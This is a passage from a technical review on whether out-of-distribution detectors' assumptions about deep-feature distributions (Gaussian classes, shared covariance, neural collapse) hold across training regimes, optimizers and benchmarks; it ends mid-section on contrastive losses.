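# Do the feature-distribution assumptions of out-of-distribution detectors hold across training regimes?

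## What feature-based detectors assume about deep features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object gives one of those thousand labels to every picture, including pictures of something else, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and separates inputs from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID) from all others. In most image research, the OOD inputs are pictures of classes that were absent from training. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system faced with a disease that was not in its training set. Without a detector, the system will label it as some other disease. A detector that flags the case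 gives the doctor a chance to catch the mistake.

The last layer of a deep image classifier is linear. It takes a vector of features from the previous layer, multiplies it by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The feature vector has 512 entries in a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and 1,024 in a SwinV2-B, a larger transformer. The usual training loss rewards features that let the linear layer tell the classes apart, but it has no explicit term for the shape of each class's feature distribution.

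Many detectors use these features directly. Most are post-hoc, meaning that the user adds a scoring rule to a finished network without retraining it. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) explain that this is practical because the strongest networks are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private, and few users could repeat that training. The user therefore applies a formula that assumes a particular feature distribution to features that depend on someone else's training choices. If the optimizer, augmentation, loss or pretraining data changes that distribution, the same formula may work on one network and fail on another.

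### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. The standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the classifier's top probability as the score and treats a low value as a sign that the input is OOD. Researchers usually set the threshold on ID data alone, at the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs, since nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like.

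FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input is scored as more likely to be OOD than a randomly chosen ID input, so random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 depends heavily on how the detector scores the least typical 5% of ID inputs, so a network with a long tail of atypical ID features can have a decent AUROC but a poor FPR95.

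Papers differ in which class they count as positive when they report FPR95. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) counts ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts OOD inputs as positive. The choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. Read literally, the second convention makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

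### The Mahalanobis detector

The detector most exposed to a change in feature shape comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. To build it, one runs the training images through the network and averages the features $z_i$ within each class $c$, which has $N_c$ images:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

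Next one subtracts from every training feature the mean of its own class, and computes a single covariance matrix from all $N$ deviations together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

A covariance matrix records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. This one pools the classes: it is the average of the separate class covariances, with each class weighted by its share of the training data. For a new input with features $z$, the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is then

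$$d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c) = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

In the sum on the right, $a_j$ is how far $z$ lies from the class mean along the $j$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training deviations along that direction. A deviation of a given size adds more to the sum in directions where training features vary less. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, stress this weighting because it lets directions with almost no variance dominate the total. Finally, the detector takes the minimum of $d_c(z)$ over all classes and rejects the input if that minimum is large, since the input is then far from every class.

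Müller and Hein separate two assumptions behind the formula, either of which can fail while the other holds. The first is that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution, which is densest at its centre and has ellipsoidal contours and tails that thin out fast. The second is that every class has the same covariance matrix, so the distributions differ only in location. If both hold, the log density of $z$ under class $c$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c(z)$ plus a constant that is the same for all classes, so ranking inputs by their smallest distance ranks them by their density under the nearest class. The distance no longer tracks density if the features aren't Gaussian, and equal distances from two classes no longer correspond to equal densities if the classes have different covariances.

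A shared covariance matrix is appealing partly because it is easier to estimate than a separate matrix for each class. ImageNet-1K, the standard large benchmark, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, or about 1,200 per class. The covariance matrix of 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate reliably from 1,200 images. Pooling the classes uses all 1.2 million images to estimate one matrix.

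Lee and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason. If the classes are Gaussians with a common covariance, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ appears in every class's density and cancels when Bayes' rule is used to compute the class probabilities. The remaining exponents are linear in $z$, as in a softmax classifier. From this they concluded that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" class-conditional Gaussians. The argument does not show that they do, because a softmax classifier can also arise from classes that are not Gaussian. One can take any overall distribution of features, divide it among the classes in proportion to the softmax probabilities, and get class distributions of almost any shape that fit the same classifier exactly.

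As empirical support, they showed that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance matched the softmax layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accepts this as support for the assumptions, but it is weak support because accuracy depends on which class mean is closest, and well-separated clusters of any shape will give accurate results.

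The detection results of 2018 are not much better as evidence on the shape of the final features. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector caught 54.5% of OOD images using the final features alone (at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images), against 32.5% for MSP. ODIN, an earlier method that perturbs the input and rescales the softmax, caught 86.6%. The Mahalanobis detector reached 96.4% once they added a small perturbation to each input and combined scores from many layers, with settings tuned on sample images from the OOD set itself. They also reported strong results when they tuned on artificially perturbed ID images instead. The field has since moved to using only the final features, as Müller and Hein note, and dropped most of these additions, so detection now depends more on the assumptions than it did in the paper that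 introduced them.

### What pooling does to tight and wide classes

The shared-covariance assumption can distort a detector's scores even when every class is perfectly Gaussian. Suppose two classes of equal size have variances of 1 and 9 along a single direction in feature space, so their pooled variance is 5. An input 4 units from either class's mean along that direction gets a score of 4²/5 = 3.2 for that class. With each class's own variance, the score would be 16 for the first class and about 1.8 for the second.

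Pooling therefore makes the detector too lenient with points near the tight class. A point four standard deviations from that class's mean, which the class would produce about once in 16,000 draws, is scored as if it were less than two away. The detector is also too strict with the wide class, whose ordinary members look more suspicious than they are.

This causes errors once a threshold is set. If the two classes are far apart, the cut-off that accepts 95% of all ID inputs is about 4.9 units from each mean. It accepts almost every member of the tight class but rejects one in ten members of the wide class. It also accepts OOD inputs up to nearly five standard deviations from the tight class's mean. Class-specific variances would have put the cut-offs at roughly 2 units for the tight class and 5.9 units for the wide one. The overall acceptance rate is 95% in both cases, so a user who looked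 only at that rate would not notice the problem.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a different weakness in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The Mahalanobis detector does well on far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from the training classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. It often fails on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes. Ren and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100 and broke the distance down by direction. The OOD images lay clearly farther out than ID images along the 120 directions of highest variance, but no farther out along the others. Because the distance sums over every direction, the uninformative directions obscured this difference, and the detector's AUROC was 74.98%.

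Their remedy fits one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all training features together without regard to class. The distance to this background Gaussian, $d_0(z)$, comes off the class distance:

$$d^{\text{rel}}_c(z) = d_c(z) - d_0(z)$$

The relative distance is in effect a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better some class accounts for the input than the background does. Along a direction that does not distinguish the classes, the class fit and the background fit are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. AUROC rose to 81.08%, and in a simulation where ID and OOD data differed in only one direction, it rose from 83.13% to 100%.

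Taken literally, the background Gaussian adds an assumption that conflicts with treating each class as Gaussian. A mixture of Gaussians with different means is not a Gaussian, so the class fits and the background fit cannot all be exact. Ren and colleagues call the background Gaussian a good proxy, which is the right way to interpret it.

### What other detectors need to be true

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption after the class features they tested failed a normality test. Their detector divides each feature vector by its length, stores the results for the whole training set, and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector (the 50th, for CIFAR-10). The method assumes no particular shape for the feature distribution, but it does assume that OOD features lie farther from the training features than ID features do, so their description of it as free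 of distributional assumptions is slightly too strong. In their experiments, nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier. The method needed compact, normalized features, and how compact they are depends heavily on training.

*ViM* (2022) starts from the observation that training features mostly vary within a limited set of directions, the principal subspace. The part of a new feature vector that sticks out of this subspace is its residual $r$. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) writes the score out, a constant $\alpha$ brings the length of the residual to the scale of the largest logits, and the result enters the softmax as the logit of an invented extra class:

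$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\|r\|}}{\sum_{c} e^{\ell_c} + e^{\alpha\|r\|}}$$

Here $\ell_c$ are the ordinary logits. The score is high when the residual is long and the logits are small, so a large logit for one class can offset a long residual.

Another group of methods edits individual feature entries, called activations, and then recomputes the logits. These methods typically end with the energy score, which is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits and tends to be high for familiar inputs. *ReAct* (2021) clips every activation above a ceiling, such as the 90th percentile of ID activations, on the premise that OOD inputs produce abnormally large ones. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large share of each input's activations and slightly adjusts the rest. SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc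 Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), multiplies all activations by $e^r$ without removing any. Here $r$ is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones, so inputs with evenly spread activations are scaled up more.

SCALE's premises are unusually explicit, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested them. SCALE's derivation assumes that activations follow a rectified Gaussian (a Gaussian with its negative values set to zero), with equal variances for ID and OOD inputs but a higher mean for ID inputs. The condition for preferring scaling to removing activations failed on three of four benchmarks, and on those three, removing activations separated ID from OOD inputs better. SCALE also fails when activations can be negative, as they can in many transformers, because the ratio $r$ then no longer measures how evenly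 the activations are spread.

The last two methods are older. Feature-norm scores use only the length of the feature vector, and a short vector suggests that the input is out of distribution. Gram-matrix detectors record the products between pairs of feature channels over the training images, often at several layers, and flag inputs whose products fall outside the usual range.

| Detector | What must be true of the features | What would break it |
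|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | OOD features lie far from all training features | Near-OOD inputs, or stray training features close to them |
| ViM | ID features stay near one subspace and OOD features leave it | OOD features that vary in the same directions as ID features |
| Feature norm | OOD feature vectors are shorter | Networks that give OOD inputs long vectors |
| ReAct | OOD inputs cause abnormally large activations | OOD activations below the ceiling |
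| ASH | The largest activations carry the useful signal | Useful signal spread over many small activations |
| SCALE | Rectified activations, less concentrated for ID than for OOD inputs | Negative activations, or the opposite pattern |
| Gram matrices | Correlations between channels are typical for ID and unusual for OOD inputs | OOD inputs with ordinary correlations |

Some of these failures have been documented. Liu and colleagues found stray features in an ImageNet network's training set that were closer to near-OOD features than to ID ones, the opposite of what a nearest-neighbour detector needs. Müller and Hein trace the claim that OOD features are short to 2023 work by Park and colleagues, which mostly used simple networks trained for a very long time, and show that it does not hold in general. A user who abandons the Mahalanobis detector because its assumptions look doubtful must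 therefore rely on a different assumption about the same features, which can also fail under some training regimes.

### The test sets

OpenOOD v1.5 is the common benchmark. Zhang and colleagues chose four in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K) and assigned near-OOD and far-OOD test sets to each. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. They also set aside OOD images for tuning, from classes that are not in the test sets, which rules out the kind of tuning that Lee and colleagues used.

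The near and far labels deserve some caution. ImageNet has so many classes that Zhang and colleagues could not sort its OOD sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how hard they were to detect. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore partly means "difficult to detect". Usage also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat iNaturalist as near-OOD.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of detector. On a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 for the Mahalanobis detector of 9.24% when the OOD images were house numbers and 83.50% when they were scenes from Places365. Their nearest-neighbour detector had a better average over five OOD sets (29.15% against 37.94%) but did three times worse than Mahalanobis on house numbers.

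A more basic problem is that many images in OOD test sets are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets used with ImageNet-1K. They found objects from the 1,000 training classes in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. In some cases the labels overlap, as when a set contains hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay, while in others the object just happens to be in the picture, like a plate beside a table knife.

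Contamination of this kind hurts some detectors more than others. When a strong network recognises the oranges in the background of a bat photograph, its confident prediction counts as an error, while a weaker network that misses the oranges and has low confidence is scored as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer (ViT) fell by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis detector. The contaminated images had hidden part of the gap between the two detectors. We need to see such gaps to tell whether one training regime suits a detector better than another.

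Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked each image by hand. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 still uses two older sets, SSB-hard and Textures, although Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of their SSB-hard sample and 25.6% of their Textures sample. This contamination may distort the benchmark's ImageNet averages.

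NINCO comes with 17 synthetic "unit tests", made up of inputs that any usable detector should reject, such as black images, uniform grey images and several kinds of noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector, its relative variant and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black image, while MSP accepted none. On a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, the same Mahalanobis detector accepted no black images.

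### Three questions to keep apart

One possible explanation for such a contrast is that the ViT has Gaussian features, the ConvNeXt does not, and training caused the difference. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The assumption concerns only ID features, so one can test it without OOD images by checking whether each class's features are normally distributed and comparing covariances across classes. Testing whether training changes the result requires networks that differ only in their training. The ConvNeXt and the ViT differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training. Some training effects also affect both assumptions at once, as would neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink to a point late in training.

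Detection may not suffer when the Gaussian assumption fails. A detector takes its threshold from the observed ID scores, not from Gaussian tail probabilities, so it only needs to rank OOD inputs as more distant than ID ones. A badly fitting Gaussian may still do that. Ren and colleagues found some evidence for this when they replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a more flexible density model that does not require Gaussian clouds, on the task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The plain score's AUROC rose slightly, from 74.91% to 76.10%, while the relative score's fell from 81.01% to 78.34%. They tested only one benchmark and a one-layer flow, so I would not rely on this result heavily.

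 It does show that a more flexible model of the features need not detect better.

A detector can also fail even when a Gaussian fits each class perfectly, because an OOD input's features can land inside a class's cluster. The best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO, a pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis detector, accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake this species for a sea lion. If a repair such as normalization (dividing each feature vector by its length) lowers the error rate, that alone does not prove that non-Gaussian features caused the errors.

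## Theory of how training shapes the feature distribution

### Softmax classifiers and Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues hoped for Gaussian features because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance $\Sigma$ lead to a softmax classifier. If class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data, its probability for a feature vector $z$ is

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot z+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$$

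The converse does not hold. A softmax classifier with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$ gives the correct class probabilities whenever

$$\pi_c\,p(z\mid c)=h(z)\,e^{w_c\cdot z+b_c}$$

where $h$ is any non-negative function that all classes share and that keeps the total probability finite. Bayes' rule divides one class's term by the sum over classes, so $h$ cancels. The Gaussian case is one choice among infinitely many, with $h(z)$ proportional to $e^{-\frac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$.

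A small example breaks both of the detector's assumptions. A single non-negative feature has density $e^{-z}$ in one class and $3e^{-3z}$ in another, and the two classes are equally common. The log odds between the classes are $2z-\log 3$, which is linear in $z$, so a softmax classifier fits them perfectly. But neither class is Gaussian, since both densities peak at zero and have one long tail, and the class variances are unequal, at 1 and 1/9.

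The missing factor $h$ matters a great deal for detection. Expanding the Mahalanobis distance gives

$$-\tfrac12 d_c(z)=-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+w_c\cdot z-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

An optimal classifier constrains only the part of the formula that is linear in $z$. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it does not affect classification, but it makes the score worsen as an input moves away from all the classes together. Because this term comes entirely from the Gaussian assumption, even a perfect softmax layer is no evidence for the part of the formula that an OOD detector needs most.

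### Neural collapse

Theory of the training process gives a stronger reason to expect a particular feature geometry. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Let $K$ be the number of equally large classes, $\mu_G$ the mean of all training features, $\Sigma_W$ the average covariance within classes, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means. For equal classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the same pooled matrix that the Mahalanobis detector calls $\Sigma$. Collapse consists of four properties:

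- NC1: each class shrinks to its mean, so $\Sigma_W\to 0$. Researchers usually track the ratio $\frac1K\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. It compares the spread within classes with the spread between them.
- NC2: the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$. Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and ten point about 96 degrees apart. The name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
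- NC3: each class's weight vector points along its centred mean, so $w_c/\|w_c\|-(\mu_c-\mu_G)/\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|\to 0$.
- NC4: the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean, so $\arg\max_c(w_c\cdot z+b_c)$ agrees with $\arg\min_c\|z-\mu_c\|$.

Most explanations use a simplified problem, the unconstrained feature model, which leaves out the images and treats each training feature as a free vector that the optimizer can move directly. The objective is the classification loss plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the weights and features. For fixed weights, the loss is convex in the features, so replacing all the features of a class with their average cannot raise the loss. It also lowers the penalty unless the features were already identical. The best solution therefore puts all the features of a class at a single point.

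*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Zhu and colleagues showed that every global optimum of this model has the full collapsed geometry, and that gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches one. A real network has less freedom because it must compute its features from images using shared weights.

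The four properties need not occur together. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three did.

### What collapse does to a Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis detector inverts the within-class covariance matrix, which approaches zero under neural collapse. If an input lies 0.5 from a class mean along one direction, that direction adds 0.5²/1 = 0.25 to the squared distance when the within-class variance is 1, and 0.5²/0.01 = 25 when the variance is 0.01. At complete collapse, the matrix is zero and has no inverse.

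Large scores do not by themselves harm detection. If the training variances shrank by the same factor in every direction while new inputs kept their distances from the class means, every score would grow by the same factor and the ranking of inputs would not change. If ordinary test features shrank along with the training features, their scores would stay the same and only inputs that remained far from the class means would score higher, which would help detection. But collapse describes only training features. A network with perfect training accuracy and imperfect test accuracy must place some test features where no training feature of their class lies. Test features will generally spread more than training features, but the theory does not predict how much more.

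Suppose features along one direction are Gaussian, with variance 0.01 for training images and 0.25 for ordinary test images. A threshold that accepts 95% of training images on this direction alone would reject about 70% of the test images. Setting the threshold on held-out ID images corrects the acceptance rate but not the weighting of directions. If a second direction has a training variance of 0.04 and the same test variance, the detector weights a deviation along the first direction four times as heavily as one along the second, although ordinary test images vary equally along both.

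This problem is more acute when there are far fewer classes than features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features, but its ten centred class means span only nine directions. As collapse proceeds, the other 503 directions contain only leftover variation, and the inverse covariance gives large weights to directions with small variance. This weighting helps detection if OOD features deviate in those directions and in-distribution test features do not, but if both deviate, the detector raises false alarms.

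Collapse does not make the classes Gaussian either. One can write a training feature as $z=\mu_c+s\,\varepsilon$, where the scale $s$ shrinks during training and the residual $\varepsilon$ has a fixed shape. If $\varepsilon$ takes only the values −1 and 1 along some direction, the class has two spikes at every positive $s$. Skewness and tail weight do not depend on scale either. Shrinking also preserves the relative differences between class covariances. Variances of 0.01 and 0.09 differ by the same factor as 1 and 9, and pooling them distorts scores just as much. In the limit, every class is a point, and the assumptions of Gaussian classes and a shared covariance hold trivially. At any earlier stage, collapse constrains the means and the overall spread but not the shape of the residuals.

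### The role of the optimizer

Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, is central to collapse. Coupled decay adds a multiple of the weights to the gradient before the optimizer processes it, while decoupled decay shrinks the weights separately. The two are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but the optimizer Adam rescales each entry of the gradient by its typical size, so it also rescales coupled decay. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay.

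Zhao and colleagues showed that this difference affects collapse. The usual metrics are hard to analyse, so they introduced a simpler condition, NC0: the weight vectors of all classes must sum to zero. Centred class means sum to zero by construction. If the means form the symmetric frame of NC2 and the weights align with them as in NC3, the weights must sum to zero as well. NC0 is therefore necessary for full collapse, though not sufficient. Its size is

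$$\alpha_t=\frac1K\Big\|\sum_c w_c\Big\|^2$$

after $t$ training steps. Under SGD, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors, because the predicted probabilities and the true label both add up to one. Only weight decay changes it. With decoupled decay of strength $\lambda$ and a constant learning rate $\eta$, the result is $\alpha_t=(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\alpha_0$, which falls exponentially to zero for any network with a linear last layer, provided that $0<\eta\lambda<2$.

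Coupled decay also gives exponential convergence, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, speeds it up. For small $\eta\lambda$, each step multiplies the sum by roughly $1-\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the momentum, so $\beta = 0.9$ makes convergence about ten times as fast as without momentum. Momentum does not appear in the formula for decoupled decay.

For Adam and AdamW, the theorems cover only the special case of sign gradient descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. They also assume that the features stay fixed in the collapsed arrangement and that only the last layer is trained, starting from zero. For each feature, the true gradient has one large negative entry that balances $K-1$ small positive ones. Taking signs makes all the entries equal in size, so they no longer balance when there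 are more than two classes. With decoupled decay, $\alpha_t$ then rises from zero towards $(K-2)^2/\lambda^2$, so NC0 fails.

With coupled decay, the optimizer adds the decay term to the loss gradient before taking the sign. As the weights grow and the gradient shrinks, the decay term starts to flip the sign of the sum, and the weights settle where gradient and decay cancel. There, the weights are a multiple of the gradient, whose entries sum to zero across classes. Zhao and colleagues proved that $\alpha_t$ goes to zero under some schedule of decreasing learning rates.

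In this simplified setting, the negative result concerns only an offset shared by every class's weights, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. Under decoupled decay, the weight matrix converges to $(2I-J)/\lambda$, where $I$ is the identity and $J$ the matrix of ones. Subtracting the average weight vector from each row leaves $\frac{2}{\lambda}(I-J/K)$, which is exactly the arrangement that full collapse requires. The subtracted vector is the same for every class, so it shifts all logits equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

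Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that real networks differ in more than an offset. They trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They used six optimizers, each with three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of weight decay. This gave 3,888 runs of 200 epochs, and further checks brought the total above 3,900. They analyzed the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy. The table gives their results for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST under a common set-up, and for each optimizer's run with the lowest NC3. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

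| Run | Optimizer | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common set-up | SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Common set-up | SGD | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Common set-up | Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Common set-up | AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Lowest NC3 | SGD | Coupled | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
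| Lowest NC3 | SGD | Decoupled | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Lowest NC3 | Adam | Coupled | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Lowest NC3 | AdamW | Decoupled | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

In the common set-up, AdamW left about five times as much relative spread within classes as Adam. Yet in its best run AdamW reached an NC1 of 0.01 and the lowest NC2 of the four, while NC0 grew and NC3 stayed high. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. Their main finding, that AdamW does not produce neural collapse, concerns the full set of properties, so AdamW can still produce tight classes. A Mahalanobis detector uses only the features, so it depends on NC1 but not on the classifier's weights.

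Zhao and colleagues also moved gradually from AdamW to Adam, training a ResNet9 on MNIST with a total weight decay of 0.0005 and shifting that decay from decoupled to coupled. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly as the coupled share grew, while validation accuracy stayed about the same. Two networks can thus have similar accuracy but different feature geometry. The gaps in NC0 and NC3 remained even when they gave AdamW weight decay several orders of magnitude larger, which addresses the concern that equal nominal decay is not equally strong in the two optimizers.

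The evidence is thinner for larger models. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K for 90 epochs showed the same contrast between Adam and AdamW. The pattern was less clear for small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. As weight decay increased, NC0 rose and then fell under both optimizers, while NC3 fell and then rose. There is no agreed cut-off for collapse, since the metrics level off above zero in practice. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) took NC3 values near 0.5 as a sign that AdamW leads to collapse, which Zhao and colleagues dispute. None of these metrics measures OOD detection, which a separate study of seven optimizers examines directly.

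### Detectors that assume collapse

Some detectors build on the collapsed geometry instead of on Gaussian classes. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, start from a consequence of NC1 and NC3. If a training feature converges to its class mean, and the centred mean lines up with the class's weight vector, then the centred feature must line up with that weight vector too. Their score for an input with predicted class $c$ is

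$$\frac{(z-\mu_G)\cdot w_c}{\|z-\mu_G\|}+a\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures the alignment, scaled by the length of $w_c$. The second is the sum of the absolute feature values, multiplied by a weight $a$ tuned on images of pure noise. A low score marks an input as OOD.

They argue that a network only has to move towards collapse, not complete it, for ID features to align better than OOD features. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set, their detector reached an AUROC of 94.44% by epoch 50, against 91.27% for MSP. Their argument for the second term, that ID features must lie far from the origin to form the symmetric frame, is less secure, because NC2 requires only fixed angles and equal lengths, which a frame of any size can satisfy.

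The optimizer result bears directly on this detector because AdamW only partly reaches NC3. The NC3 values of Zhao and colleagues start near 1.41, the distance between two unrelated matrices of unit length. If the values are read as such distances, AdamW's 0.78 and 0.49 correspond to overall cosines of about 0.70 and 0.88 between weights and means, against 0.96 and 0.99 for Adam. Part of the gap may come from the common offset in the weights. Subtracting the average weight vector before computing the score leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but whether it restores the alignment in trained networks is an empirical question.

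Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) take a different route in *NECO*. They find the principal components of the ID training features, keep the first $d$ in a projection $P$, and compute the share of a new feature's length that survives it:

$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|Pz\|}{\|z\|}$$

ID inputs should score near one and OOD inputs near zero. This requires NC1 and NC2, which confine ID features to a small subspace, and a further property called NC5, in which the mean of the OOD features becomes orthogonal to every ID class mean. This trend appeared in a ResNet-18 and a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data.

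NC5 is a weaker condition than the detector requires, because it constrains only the mean of the OOD features. Let $u$ be a vector orthogonal to the ID subspace and $v$ a much longer vector inside it. If half the OOD features equal $u+v$ and the other half $u-v$, their mean is $u$ and NC5 holds exactly. Every OOD feature still lies mostly in the ID subspace, so all the OOD inputs get high scores.

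NECO does not use the classifier's weights, so a failure of NC0 or NC3 does not invalidate its formula. The weaker NC1 and NC2 that AdamW showed in the common set-up would hurt NECO, but the geometry of AdamW's best run might not. *EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two approaches by combining a feature's angle to the ID subspace with the entropy of the softmax output. It measures the angle from an origin computed from the classifier's weights and biases, and the justification for this origin relies on NC3 and NC4. Replacing the origin with the mean training feature lowered the average AUROC on four ImageNet OOD sets from 92.71% to 90.35%, so most of the performance does not depend on it. Detectors described as based on neural collapse therefore differ considerably in how much the choice of optimizer can affect them.

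### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains a network without class labels. The network sees two altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar features while pushing the features of other images away. The standard loss, InfoNCE, compares a normalized feature $u$ with the feature $v$ of the same image's other version and with the features $v_j$ of other images, called negatives:

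$$-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot v/\tau}+\sum_j e^{u\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss penalises near neighbours. With infinitely many negatives, the loss splits into two parts. The first is smallest when both versions of an image have the same feature, and the second is smallest when the features of all images are spread uniformly over the unit sphere.

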